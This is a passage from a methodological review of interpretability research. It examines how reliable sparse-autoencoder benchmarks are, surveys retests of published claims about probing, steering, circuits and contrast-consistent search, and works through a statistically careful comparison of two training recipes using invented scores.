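| Sparse probing, combined concepts, $k=16$ | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR top-100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

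Sparse probing tracked the direction match fairly well, but it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from one another on easy tasks. With 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP had no relationship with the direction match at its usual setting of ten features. At 500 features it correlated better, but the correlation was even stronger (0.71) in a control test on features that the SAEs had no room to learn.

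At its usual setting, SCR gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, though the metric looks acceptable if one excludes the perfect SAE. A plausible reason for the low score is that a perfect SAE stores an unwanted concept in one or two features, so removing ten also removes several that the probe depends on. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when the evaluator removes 100 or 500 features.

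These correlations pool SAEs with different sparsity levels. The direction match tended to rise or level off as L0 increased, so a metric could correlate with it just by rising with the number of active features. The sparse probing results are therefore weaker evidence about comparisons at a fixed L0, which is how researchers should compare designs.

### A shuffled decoder

Chanin also damaged a real SAE, from Gemma Scope, by shuffling its decoder. Each feature was still active on the same texts but contributed another feature's direction to the reconstruction. The resulting SAE is useless for reconstructing activations or steering a model.

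| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Three of the six scores didn't change, because they depend only on when features are active and never use the decoder. They are still valid for detecting a concept in text, which needs only the encoder, and the shuffled SAE is as good as the original for that purpose. But a higher score on these three metrics is no evidence that an SAE will be better for steering or editing a model.

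The steadiest metrics are among those that failed to detect the damage, while the noisy SCR score fell to zero. The TPP score also fell, but it varied so much across three scorings that the drop isn't significant on its own ($p\approx0.1$).

### How far synthetic results carry over

A metric's failure on synthetic data is more informative than its success. The synthetic activations are sums of known directions, so they fit the assumption behind SAEs. If a perfect SAE still scores below imperfect ones on SCR, a high SCR score can't guarantee a better SAE. A metric that succeeds on synthetic data could still fail on real activations, which may include structure that the synthetic model lacks. Autointerpretability and RAVEL can't be tested this way because they need real text or a real language model.

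One objection is that the synthetic tasks may be poor imitations of the real ones. Chanin reran the test on three variants of the synthetic model. SCR's correlation with the direction match was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, 0.30 when features were active less often and −0.10 when they were active more often. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so chance could explain part of these differences, but there is no good reason to assume that SCR behaves the same way on real models as it does on one synthetic model.

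Results from a real language model support this too. Chanin followed four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through 1.5 billion tokens of training, and TPP scores with 50 or more features removed fell in all four. Unless longer training makes SAEs worse at separating concepts, TPP at those settings measures something other than how well SAEs separate concepts.

Ranking SAE designs on synthetic data is different from using it to test metrics. When all the synthetic features were equally common, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. On a real model, partly random TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones, and they infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the synthetic data. That inference is weak, because they argue elsewhere that these scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has recovered the true features. Whether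 TopK's advantage carries over to real models is still unknown.

### When a flawed metric can still rank methods

A bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too high gives everyone's weight wrongly but still shows who is heavier. In the same way, a metric can rank methods correctly if $b$ is the same for all of them and $a$ is positive. Korznikov and colleagues give an example from the synthetic model that Chanin used, with SAEs set to 20 active features:

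| Design | Variance explained | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but its features matched the true ones poorly. The score was misleading as an absolute measure, but it ranked the four designs correctly. With 100 active features, only two designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. Four designs are too few to show that the ranking is reliable, and it failed on the earlier synthetic data, where the best and worst designs had the same score.

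A failed null check therefore most weakens the claim that a high score proves an explanation is good. It also weakens comparisons in which $b$ probably differs between the things compared. Heap and colleagues found that autointerpretability scores rose with language model size in both random and trained networks, so a higher score on a larger model doesn't show that training gave it clearer features. A larger SAE may likewise score higher on probing because it has more chances to match a concept by luck.

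Comparisons between similar SAEs on one model are safer, but small gaps are still hard to interpret. On one-feature probing, learning the decoder directions instead of leaving them random raised the score by only 0.03. If a new design gains 0.01 on that metric, the gain may not come from better directions, even if it holds across many seeds.

These results affect the five comparison papers unevenly. Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs best on five metrics, including SCR and TPP. Without those two, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three of the remaining six. Chanin didn't test the absorption metric, so the main absorption result is unaffected. *MIB* included random circuits, which did far worse than the best method, so its faithfulness score at least separates good circuits from arbitrary ones. *Pando* depends least on a proxy, because it measures how well an auditor predicts the model's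 decisions on new cases. Its null baseline is an auditor who sees only the examples.

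## Published comparisons that did not hold up

Researchers have retested several well-known claims about interpretability methods, and the results have often changed. The reasons differ from case to case, so the retests fall into four groups:

- The result fails on rerunning. Someone repeats the comparison with new seeds or new data of the same kind, and the advantage disappears.
- The result vanishes against a stronger baseline. The new method performs as reported, but a better-chosen or better-tuned rival does as well.
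- The result reverses in another setting. An equally defensible metric, patching rule or way of choosing features changes the order or removes the difference.
- The result doesn't carry to new models. It holds on the models in the original study but not on others.

Retests are noisy too. Suppose a paper reports a gap of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02, which gives a p-value just below 0.05. If the true gap is exactly 0.04, an identical retest will reach significance only about half the time. Even a retest that finds a gap of 0.01 with the same standard error doesn't contradict the paper, because the difference between the two estimates is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.028.

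### Disentanglement methods

Before SAEs, disentanglement researchers had a similar aim of learning representations in which each number corresponds to one property of an image, such as an object's shape, size or position. Most methods modified the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, adds random noise to them and reconstructs the image. In 2017 and 2018 researchers proposed several new training losses for this network, each meant to separate the properties better.

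Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, reimplemented six disentanglement methods. They trained each one on seven datasets, at six regularisation strengths and with 50 seeds, for a total of 12,600 models, all with the same network architecture and optimiser. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Training many models and keeping the best one doesn't solve this, because the researchers found no way to recognise a good model without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset.

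They also proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data without further assumptions. For example, if two properties $a$ and $b$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, then $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and follow that distribution. Either pair could have generated the same images, so no method can identify the right pair from the images alone. Real data may have structure that helps, but a method then succeeds only if its built-in biases match that structure.

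Most of the methods made the noisy numbers less correlated with one another, as their losses were designed to do. However, researchers normally use the numbers without the added noise as the representation, and for most methods those became more correlated as regularisation increased.

The six methods may still differ in quality. As with SAE recipes, a method with a better average can lose many comparisons between single runs, so a ranking from a few runs can easily fail to replicate even when a real difference exists.

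The choice of metric adds further uncertainty. Five of the six disentanglement metrics in the study agreed strongly on some datasets but only mildly on others. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also found systematic differences between metrics.

### Probes built on SAE features

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that, on a single dataset, probes trained on SAE features slightly outperformed probes trained on ordinary activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* retested the idea on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B.

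The main test imitates a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one with the best validation score and uses it on new data. It compares the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

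A second experiment tested a possible explanation for the earlier gain. Anthropic's SAE probes used each feature's maximum activation across the text, and its baseline used the maximum of each activation dimension. Taking the maximum puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because an individual dimension usually has no meaning of its own and its maximum carries little information. The retest therefore added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

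| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and learned attention | 8.7% |

The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets for the experiment on whole texts, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If the sample was actually 46, the stronger baseline changed the result on about five datasets. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but SAE probes lost on most datasets under every version of the test. The original gain might still be real on Anthropic's dataset, which the researchers couldn't obtain, but it did not hold for probing in general when tested against a stronger baseline on a wider set of tasks.

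One objection is that the baselines had a tuning advantage. The practitioner could choose among five kinds of ordinary probe, while the SAE probes used only logistic regression. The researchers accept that further work might improve SAE probes but argue that baselines should receive the same effort.

SAE features also seemed useful for finding errors in datasets. One feature flagged ungrammatical sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, but logistic regression later found the same kind of error. Where a vote of three language models differed from the original label, the SAE feature matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over all examples, so the feature must have done worse where the original labels were right.

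The same study tested whether newer SAE designs make better probes. Probing scores rose slightly across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not significant. Eight designs are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar negative result in March 2025. SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests that differed from the training examples. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent.

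### SAE steering after AxBench

*AxBench* found that SAEs were far worse than prompting and finetuning at steering, and several later papers attribute this to the choice of features. The benchmark's own results already suggested that this choice matters. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well therefore isn't necessarily good for steering towards it.

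Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example. One feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary", but strengthening it makes the model write "school" over and over. To avoid such features, they use an output score. They find the 20 words most closely associated with a feature's decoder direction, strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

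$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}},\qquad P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 words, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A high score means that the feature makes the model produce the words associated with it.

The table compares their steering scores on Gemma-2-9B with those from *AxBench*. LoRA finetunes a model by training only a small number of added parameters.

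| Method | Source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Retest | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | Retest | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means | *AxBench* | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering features improves SAE scores two- to threefold, making SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But much of the improvement appeared before they filtered any features. At layer 31, the score rose by 0.247 without the filter and by another 0.083 with it. Filtering multiplied the unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

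The rise without the filter probably comes from the change in evaluation. The retest used a different judging model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions, but took the other methods' scores from *AxBench*. If the new evaluation raises scores in general, ReFT-r1 and LoRA would also have scored higher under it. The SAE's apparent lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) is therefore weak evidence that the SAE is better.

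The filter also removes concepts from the SAE average, because *AxBench* pairs each concept with one SAE feature. The other methods' averages still cover all 500 concepts. A threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of features chosen at random from all layers. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts, or count a concept without a usable feature as a failure for SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the SAE feature labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. They matched each feature with the tag that best fitted the posts on which it was active. After filtering the matches, they kept the 50 best for each site and chose a steering strength for each feature by cross-validation. They developed the method on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and reserved layer 17 for a final check. On several sites, SAE steering came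 close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but remained below prompting.

As a control, they also steered with 100 random features under the old labels, and the scores were largely consistent with those in *AxBench*. The original numbers were therefore reproducible, and the improvement came from the new features and labels. Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and they didn't rerun LoRA on them. Easier concepts probably don't explain all of it, because the large gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed with the new labels.

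Other work supports the point about selection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised average steering scores on all three Gemma and Qwen models tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer.

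Another defensible setting can thus change whether SAEs rank behind finetuning and difference-in-means, although neither of the two main retests compared all the methods on equal terms. Prompting kept its lead in both. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to match because the models learned to follow prompts during training.

Their labelling method gave a positive result on Gemma, but they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with it. The Llama experiment used SAEs from a different collection, so the cause could be the model, the SAEs or settings that suited only Gemma.

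### Circuit scores and rankings

Researchers found the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, the one for the Mary-and-John task, by hand. They reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and changed only the test.

The original test replaced the activations of whole components outside the circuit with their average over other sentences, but only at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they used activations from a single altered sentence instead of an average, and when they made replacements at every token position instead of only particular ones. Across these variants, the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

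As with percentage gains, the result depended on whether averaging came before or after division. The original score divided the circuit's average preference by the full model's average preference. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives much higher scores, because sentences on which the full model has almost no preference can get huge percentages, which reached tens of thousands for a few sentences.

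Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if a researcher defines a circuit as a set of connections, the test should replace connections rather than whole components. Other choices depend on the research question. Setting activations to zero removes all the information they carry, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model chooses between the names. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit.

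The same problem affected a ranking of circuit discovery methods. An earlier study ran three methods on tiny models compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. None of the three fully recovered it.

Miller and colleagues traced the errors to a mismatch between how the discovery methods tested connections and how the official answer was defined. One of these models calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The discovery methods replaced activations with those from another input, so they correctly found that replacing this connection's activations made no difference. But the official answer included the connection because setting it to zero would break the model.

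Miller and colleagues also defined the correct circuit by the same kind of replacement that the methods use, and adapted two of the methods to score individual connections. With these changes, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly on both models tested, so the earlier differences in accuracy disappeared in another defensible setting. The methods may still not be equally good, because a test on which they all get a perfect score can't detect a difference between them. Discovery methods did differ in *MIB*'s later comparison on larger models.

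### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to find out whether a model's activations represent a statement as true, without using any labelled answers. For each yes-or-no question, it creates one text that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A probe assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

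The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes one of them to zero, so the probe can't output 0.5 every time.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. Without the correction, the models' answers were 62.8% accurate, so using them as the baseline would have raised the apparent gain from 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points. A probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%.

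The gain of 4 points varied widely between models:

| Model | Corrected answers | CCS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | +5.7 |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | +1.7 |

Treating the five models as the units of analysis gives a 95% interval from −2.9 to 11.0 points, so these results don't establish that CCS would do better on a new model. On a sixth model, T0, the model's own answers were 12.9 points more accurate than CCS, but Burns and colleagues reasonably left T0 out of the average because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

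CCS also got a little help from the labels. Its loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "yes", so the evaluation tried both and kept the higher accuracy. A probe that is right 40% of the time would count as 60% accurate.

The main criticism of CCS is that it can find a property other than truth. A probe that gives $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for long questions, and the reverse for short ones, has a loss of zero, the same as a probe that detects truth perfectly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the same is true of any yes-or-no property of a question, and reports experiments in which unsupervised methods like CCS find some other prominent property instead of the correct answer.

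*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why CCS may not find truth. The most obvious difference between the two texts in each pair is that one says "yes" and the other says "no". CCS removes this difference by subtracting each group's average, then tends to find the next most prominent difference, which may or may not be truth.

The strongest evidence for CCS comes from misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. On these datasets, CCS evidently found something closely related to the correct answer. The critics don't dispute the reported accuracies. They argue that CCS can fail on data where something else stands out more, so its advantage can reverse in another setting, and a user without labels would have no easy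 way to notice.

### Replications that succeeded

In 2023, Anthropic reported that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* repeated the work on a different one-layer model, using an SAE with 16,384 features trained for about 12 hours on one GPU. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 92% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Of the first eight ordinary features examined, six seemed interpretable, including one for words in headlines and one for phrases such as "and I".

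The replication confirms that the method can find interpretable features, but it gives a poor estimate of how many. Finding six interpretable features in a sample of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere from 35% to 97%. The sample also excluded the roughly 60% of features that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, which did not seem interpretable. In one of Anthropic's SAEs, only 7% of features were this rare and another 4% were never active. The replication's simpler way of resetting inactive features may explain the difference. Its code also had a bug in how it scaled the decoder.

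*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing, a later Anthropic method. Circuit tracing trains an SAE-like network to imitate a language model's internal computations, then graphs how the network's features affect one another. Goodfire applied it to GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier research had identified neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

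As expected, the graph contained features that promote large numbers, but some behaved differently from the known neurons. One feature promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when that year was 1790. Goodfire considers the replication broadly successful and suggests that the tracing network may break the computation into different parts from those in the model. The graph came from a single sentence, and the researchers chose by hand which features to describe, so the study shows that the method can find relevant features but doesn't measure how reliably it does so.

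Both replications support claims that a method works, which are easier to confirm than claims that it works better than another. A few clearly interpretable features are enough to show that an SAE can find such features, but a small change in either method's score can reverse a comparison.

### The cases by fault

| Main fault | Case | Original result | Result of the retest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
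| Too few seeds and settings | Disentanglement methods | New training losses separate properties better | Seeds and settings seem to matter more than the method | Fails on rerunning |
| Weak baseline and a single dataset | SAE probes | Slightly better than ordinary probes | Better on 8.7% of datasets | Vanishes against a stronger baseline |
| One way of choosing features | SAE steering | Far behind finetuning and prompting | Close to finetuning on selected concepts, still behind prompting | Partly reverses in another setting |
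| One way of replacing activations | Mary-and-John circuit | Recovers 87% of the model's preference | From below 0% to above 100% | Changes in another setting |
| Correct answer defined by a different test | Circuit discovery on compiled models | Three methods make errors | All three are perfect | Difference vanishes in another setting |
| Loss that other properties also satisfy | Contrast-consistent search | 4 points better than the model's answers | Can find a property other than truth | Can reverse in another setting |
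| Tuning on one model | SAE steering with new labels | Close to finetuning on Gemma-2-9B | Poor steering on Llama-3.1-8B | Doesn't carry to a new model |

This table does not show that most comparisons of interpretability methods fail, because researchers tend to retest results that are influential or that they already doubt, and a failed retest is easier to publish than a successful one. Suppose 40 of 200 published comparisons are wrong, and researchers retest 20 of the wrong ones and 16 of the 160 sound ones. If they then publish 18 of the failures and 6 of the successes, readers would see a failure rate of 75%, although the true rate is 20%.

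The published cases could also understate the problem, because nobody has retested most comparisons. Some faults, such as an unlucky training run in a widely used SAE, also affect both the original comparison and the retest.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. The steering result from *AxBench* failed if the claim was that SAEs can't compete with finetuning, but held up if the claim was that prompting works best. Researchers could also count the finding that SAEs score well on random networks, or leave it out because it concerns a metric and not a ranking. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of published comparisons, decide in advance what counts as a failure, and publish every retest.

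## A procedure for making a defensible comparison

The example below works through a comparison between an established recipe for training SAEs (A) and a new one (B), using invented scores. The researcher trains SAEs with both recipes on an early and a late layer of each of three language models (P, Q and R), with five seeds per layer, and scores them on three metrics.

### The plan

Before training the SAEs for the comparison, the researcher publishes a dated plan with these decisions:

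- The claim is that, at the same sparsity, single features in B's SAEs match concepts better than single features in A's.
- The target quantity is the average difference, B minus A, over the six combinations of model and layer, each with equal weight.
- The primary metric is accuracy on sae-probes with one feature.
- The smallest difference that matters is 0.5 points, where a point is 0.01 of a score.
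- The secondary metrics are the autointerpretability score and SCR top-10.
- Both recipes get the same number of tuning trials, on a fourth language model.
- Every SAE has an L0 of 80, and the researcher scores only the final checkpoint.
- A collapsed training run keeps whatever score it gets.
- An SAE with random weights and the same L0 serves as a null baseline.

The list includes SCR only because older papers report it; *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using it. RAVEL would have been a better choice, but SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B.

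The checkpoint rule prevents a mistake that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found in comparisons of game-playing programs. The developers of one method, CURL, had reported maximum scores instead of final ones. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results, although CURL had seemed better.

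### The pilot

The researcher first trains five SAEs with recipe A on P's early layer, using seeds that the main study will not reuse. Their scores are 76.4, 75.5, 76.2, 75.4 and 76.0, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Scoring one SAE five times gives a standard deviation of 0.1.

Evaluation noise therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance between runs ($0.1^2/0.44^2$). *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents, calls this fraction the noise share. Because it is so small here, scoring each SAE once is enough. If it were 80%, rescoring would be a good use of computing time.

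Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the researcher plans with a cautious value of 0.68, which the true value would exceed about one time in five. With this value, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 29 runs of each recipe to detect an average difference of 0.5 points with 80% power. The researcher rounds this up to 30 and trains five runs of each recipe on each of six combinations of model and layer, for a total of 60 SAEs.

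### Thirty paired differences

Each pair of SAEs shares a seed, so both recipes use the training texts in the same order. Each layer has its own five seeds, so the six rows below are independent except for any real similarity between layers and models.

| Model | Layer | B − A on each seed, in points | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Early | 2.5, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4, 1.7 | 1.9 |
| P | Late | 0.7, 1.9, 1.8, 1.1, 2.0 | 1.5 |
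| Q | Early | 1.5, 0.2, 1.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q | Late | 0.4, 1.8, 0.9, 1.9, 0.5 | 1.1 |
| R | Early | 0.9, −0.5, 0.3, −0.6, 0.4 | 0.1 |
| R | Late | −0.7, 0.6, −0.4, 0.5, −0.5 | −0.1 |

The average difference is 0.9 points. Its uncertainty depends on whether the claim is about these three models or about language models in general.

For these three models, only variation between seeds matters. The differences have a pooled within-row standard deviation of 0.60, so the average of the 30 differences has a standard error of $0.60/\sqrt{30}=0.11$. With 24 degrees of freedom (four from each row), the 95% interval is 0.7 to 1.1.

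To make a claim about language models beyond those tested, the researcher fits a mixed-effects model. The estimated standard deviation of B's true advantage between language models is 0.83 points, while the layers within a model differ by no more than noise would explain. The interval is now computed from three model averages, so it has only two degrees of freedom.

| Target | Estimate | 95% interval |
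|---|---|---|
| Average over the tested models and layers | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Model P | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Model Q | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Model R | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Average over all models of this kind | 0.9 | −1.2 to 3.0 |
| One new model | 0.9 | −3.3 to 5.1 |

B is better than A on P and Q by more than the smallest difference that matters. On R, the whole interval lies within 0.5 points of zero, so the two recipes are equivalent there. The data provide almost no evidence about a fourth model.

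On the secondary metrics, B gains 0.4 points in autointerpretability (0.0 to 0.8, $p=0.038$) and 1.8 points in SCR (0.2 to 3.4, $p=0.030$). The smaller p-value, 0.030, is above the 0.025 threshold for the first step of Holm's procedure, so neither gain counts as established.

The researcher also reports the primary result in relative terms. A's accuracy is 76.0% and B's is 76.9%, so B is 1.2% more accurate (0.9% to 1.5%) and makes 3.8% fewer errors (2.8% to 4.7%). The random SAE scores 66.0%, so B's margin over it is 9% larger than A's.

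We can conclude from the data: "At an L0 of 80, recipe B scored 0.9 points higher than recipe A on one-feature sae-probes, averaged over two layers in each of three language models (95% interval 0.7 to 1.1; five seeds per layer). The gain was 1.7 points on model P and 1.0 on model Q, with no meaningful difference on model R, so we cannot predict the gain on other models."

### A careless analysis of the same scores

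A less careful researcher could write: "Recipe B consistently outperforms recipe A across language models and metrics ($p<0.0001$), with gains of up to 12%."

Every number in that sentence comes from the same data. An ordinary t-test on the 30 differences gives $t=5.4$ and $p<0.0001$, but only because it treats them as independent. A test on the three model averages, which suits a claim about language models in general, gives $p=0.21$. All three metrics are significant if the p-values are left uncorrected. The 12% is the relative increase in SCR from 15.0 to 16.8, which looks large because SCR started low.

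The conclusion is false even for the models in the study. B had no advantage on R, where it lost five of the ten pairs.

### Existing decision rules

Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding when a result is strong or stable enough to report. The rules test different things, and few of their thresholds have a mathematical basis.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose a rule based on the probability that method B outscores method A in a single paired run. A researcher estimates this probability from the share of pairs B wins and bootstraps a 95% interval. The researcher declares B better on the task only if the interval's lower end exceeds 0.5, so that chance is an unlikely explanation, and its upper end exceeds 0.75, so that the data are compatible with a meaningful advantage.

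They tested the rule in simulations based on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology, with 50 data splits per method. It wrongly picked a winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. Comparing single runs gave false wins about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. Requiring the average gap to at least match a typical published improvement gave few false wins but missed about 90%.

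The 0.75 threshold is a convention that worked well on those tasks. If scores are normally distributed and independent, it corresponds to an average gap of 0.95 single-run standard deviations. In the worked example, that is 0.4 points, which is less than the smallest difference that matters. When scores vary little between runs, a method could therefore pass the test with an improvement too small to matter.

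The rule also needs many pairs. With five pairs, B has to win all of them to pass, which happens only 24% of the time when its true probability of winning each pair is 0.75. About 30 pairs would give 80% power. In the worked example, B passes on P and Q, winning all ten pairs on each, and fails on R.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for autointerpretability scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation while changing one part of the pipeline, preferably the random draw of texts, then calculates the ICC and the overlap between the top-ranked features in different repetitions. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the overlap should be at least twice what chance would produce.

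Both thresholds come from other fields. The ICC scale is from a guideline in a chiropractic journal, and the overlap criterion refers to work on selecting input variables for classifiers. The overlap threshold, twice the chance level, is also very lenient. If a researcher picks the top ten of 250 features, two random lists share 0.4 features on average, so a metric can pass when its lists share an average of just over 0.8 features out of ten.

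The check suits someone choosing individual features to study. A researcher comparing two SAEs' average scores should instead score both SAEs on each draw and report how much the difference in their averages varies across draws.

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest rerunning discovery on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs and calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share 89% of their connections. The researchers call the threshold tentative and do not derive it. The average in their bootstrap tests was 0.561, so most circuits would need a caveat about stability.

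*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes a rule for companies that may have to file explanations of their AI systems under the EU's AI Act. The company runs a multiverse analysis and finds the share of analyses that give the most common claim. It can file that claim if the share is at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The most common claim about the Mary-and-John circuit had a share of 41%, so it failed at all three.

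Even a comparison that passes leaves considerable disagreement among analyses. If 80% of them lead to the same claim, two chosen at random still disagree between 32% and 36% of the time.

The same rule can apply to a comparison of methods. In the earlier multiverse example, recipe B won 20 of 24 analyses, or 83%, which passes at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%. However, this share depends on which analyses the researcher includes, and adding several near-copies of a favourable one would raise it.

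### Derived thresholds and conventions

| Threshold | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Minimum reliable difference of $3.93s$ for two single scores | Derived from five repeat scores, given a 5% error rate |
| Number of training runs | Derived from the noise and the smallest difference that matters, given 5% error and 80% power |
| Holm's limits | Derived from the number of tests, given a 5% error rate |
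| Probability of outperforming of 0.75 (Bouthillier and colleagues) | Convention, supported by simulations on five tasks |
| ICC of 0.5 and twice the chance overlap (van der Ben and colleagues) | Conventions from other fields |
| Jaccard index of 0.8 (Méloux and colleagues) | Tentative suggestion |
| Share of $1-\alpha$ (*Explanation Multiplicity*) | Follows from the tolerance, which a regulator or standards body must choose |

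The derived thresholds also depend on conventions, such as a 5% error rate and 80% power. But given those figures, the rest is arithmetic that a critic can check. The other thresholds are reasonable prompts for a closer look but poor grounds for automatically accepting or rejecting a paper, especially in a field whose standards Barez and colleagues describe as still evolving.

The smallest difference that matters depends on what a user would do with the better method, so it can't come from a formula. Researchers should explain their choice.

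### Intervals or significance tests

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals instead of significance tests. They argue that a test reduces the evidence to a yes or no, that readers often take a non-significant result as proof of no difference, and that enough data can make a trivial difference significant.

The worked example supports them. The intervals for the separate models show how large B's advantage is and that it disappears on model R, neither of which can be seen from the p-value below 0.0001.

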